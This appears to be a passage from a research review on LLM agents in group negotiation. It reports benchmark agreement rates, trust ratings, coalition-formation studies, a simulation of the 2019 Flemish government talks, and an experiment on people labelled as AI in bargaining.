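| Grok-4.1-Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0% | 41.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% |
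| GPT-5.4-Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached agreement almost every time, but two thirds of those agreements left at least one party worse off than no deal would have. Ranking by agreement rate alone would put it first, even though it had the lowest rate of sound agreements.

Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast with reasoning had the opposite problem. Two of the four ordinary parties were told to bargain hard, and they rejected 72% (Gemini) and 81% (Grok) of the proposals that met their fallbacks. Waiting carried no penalty until the last round, and successful talks took more than 12 rounds on average. Hard bargaining didn't have to end in failure, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the same instructions and still reached agreement in 94.5% of games.

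#### Trust without agreement

The same parties negotiated 20 times in a row. In some versions of the experiment, they rated one another's trustworthiness after each negotiation and saw their own ratings in the next. By the fifth negotiation, Gemini and Grok agents gave the disruptive party the lowest rating in at least 82.5% of assessments. The ratings alone did not significantly increase agreement.

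Ratings helped more when the agents also had instructions on how to use them. In a setting with only one hard bargainer, Grok's agreement rate rose 23 percentage points, from 45.5% to 68.5%. Gemini's largest gain was 16 points. The instructions helped only when the ratings were informative. When Sarker and colleagues gave every party the same fixed rating, agreement fell in three of four comparisons, and with random ratings no change was statistically significant.

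Even when agents knew which party was disruptive, the others still had trouble agreeing among themselves. Some trusted a proposer but rejected its offer because they hoped for a better one later. Others voted against a deal because they expected the disruptive party to reject it, although the deal could pass without that party's vote.

Three of the four reasoning models almost never accepted a deal worse than their fallback, so this mistake may be rare in current frontier systems. Holding out may persist, since even fully rational parties do it in Miettinen and Vanberg's model.

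### Choosing partners and dividing influence

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let six agents form their own teams to answer questions. Two agents ran GPT-4, two ran Claude 3 Opus and two ran Llama 3 70B. An arrangement counted as stable if no agent preferred to join another team or work alone. Runs ended in a stable arrangement 41.8% of the time with plain instructions, and 73.2% of the time when the agents were told to compare the teams' skills, costs and payoffs step by step.

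These figures probably don't measure how well the agents found stable coalitions. A team of k agents produces its combined skill score minus 0.15 × k^1.3, and its members share the result equally. With the skill scores that Guo and colleagues report, an agent working alone gets between 0.51 and 0.57, while no team of two or more can give its members more than 0.20 each, so the only stable arrangement is for all six agents to work alone. Guo and colleagues checked stability by asking the agents which team they preferred, so the figures mainly reflect how consistently the agents answered. Their theory also predicts that stability will decline in larger groups, but every run used six agents, so they didn't test this. All three models date from 2024.

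In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the talks that produced the 2019 government of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. They trained versions of Gemma 3 27B on the manifestos of the three parties in that government. The version for the largest party, N-VA, also played the formateur and drafted an agreement on each of 22 policy areas over four rounds.

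The researchers measured influence by tracing each clause of the final agreement back to the manifestos. A party got three points for a clause that survived intact, two for a clause that survived in weaker form, and one for contributing to a combined proposal.

| Party | Seats | Share of the coalition's seats | Share of influence in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-VA | 35 | 50.0% | 40.0% |
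| CD&V | 19 | 27.1% | 31.8% |
| Open Vld | 16 | 22.9% | 28.2% |

The three parties had 70 of the 124 seats in parliament, and no two of them had a majority, so this coalition needed all three. Patient parties bargaining under unanimity would each get a third. The simulated shares lie between equal shares and the proportional shares that Gamson's law predicts for cabinet posts.

The simulation's design limits what we can conclude from these results. The formateur received each party's Banzhaf index as an input, so the influence shares are not independent evidence about bargaining power. When Van Mulders and colleagues used an untrained version of the model as formateur, it favoured moderate parties even though it received the same indices. The score also gives a clause on animal welfare the same weight as one on education. Because the formateur always wrote a final agreement, the simulation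 can't show how often such talks would fail.

About 10% of the simulated provisions matched the real coalition agreement, and another 36% matched it in part. Some of these matches could come from memorization, because Gemma 3 was released years after the real agreement and its training data may have included it. About 29% of the simulated provisions had no basis in any manifesto. Many of those that were not in the real agreement contained invented details, such as budgets and deadlines.

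### When people think they are bargaining with AI

An AI agent's results also depend on how people treat it. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested this with 2,234 people in the United States. Groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could settle the division by staying on the same split for ten seconds. The groups stayed together for ten rounds. Each player saw the other two labelled as human or AI, but all the players were human.

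The table covers groups that contained both labels.

| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the agreement | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than players labelled as human. About 71% of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined, and the rest came from being left out of agreements. The gap remained when all three players joined the agreement. It was nearly twice as large in groups with two players labelled as human as in groups with two labelled as AI.

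The difference was already present in the opening offers. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. The players labelled as AI received smaller offers and were still slightly less likely to be included, whereas in the Baron–Ferejohn model proposers favour partners who will accept less.

Some participants read that the AI players were acting on behalf of a human, while others read that they were acting independently. The gap was £0.148 per round in the first case and £0.160 in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A person who sends an AI agent to negotiate might therefore get worse terms than one who negotiates directly.

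Real AI agents may bargain differently from the people who carried the label, so the 18% is not a forecast of their earnings. But a more capable model might still face the penalty, because it came from how people responded to the label.
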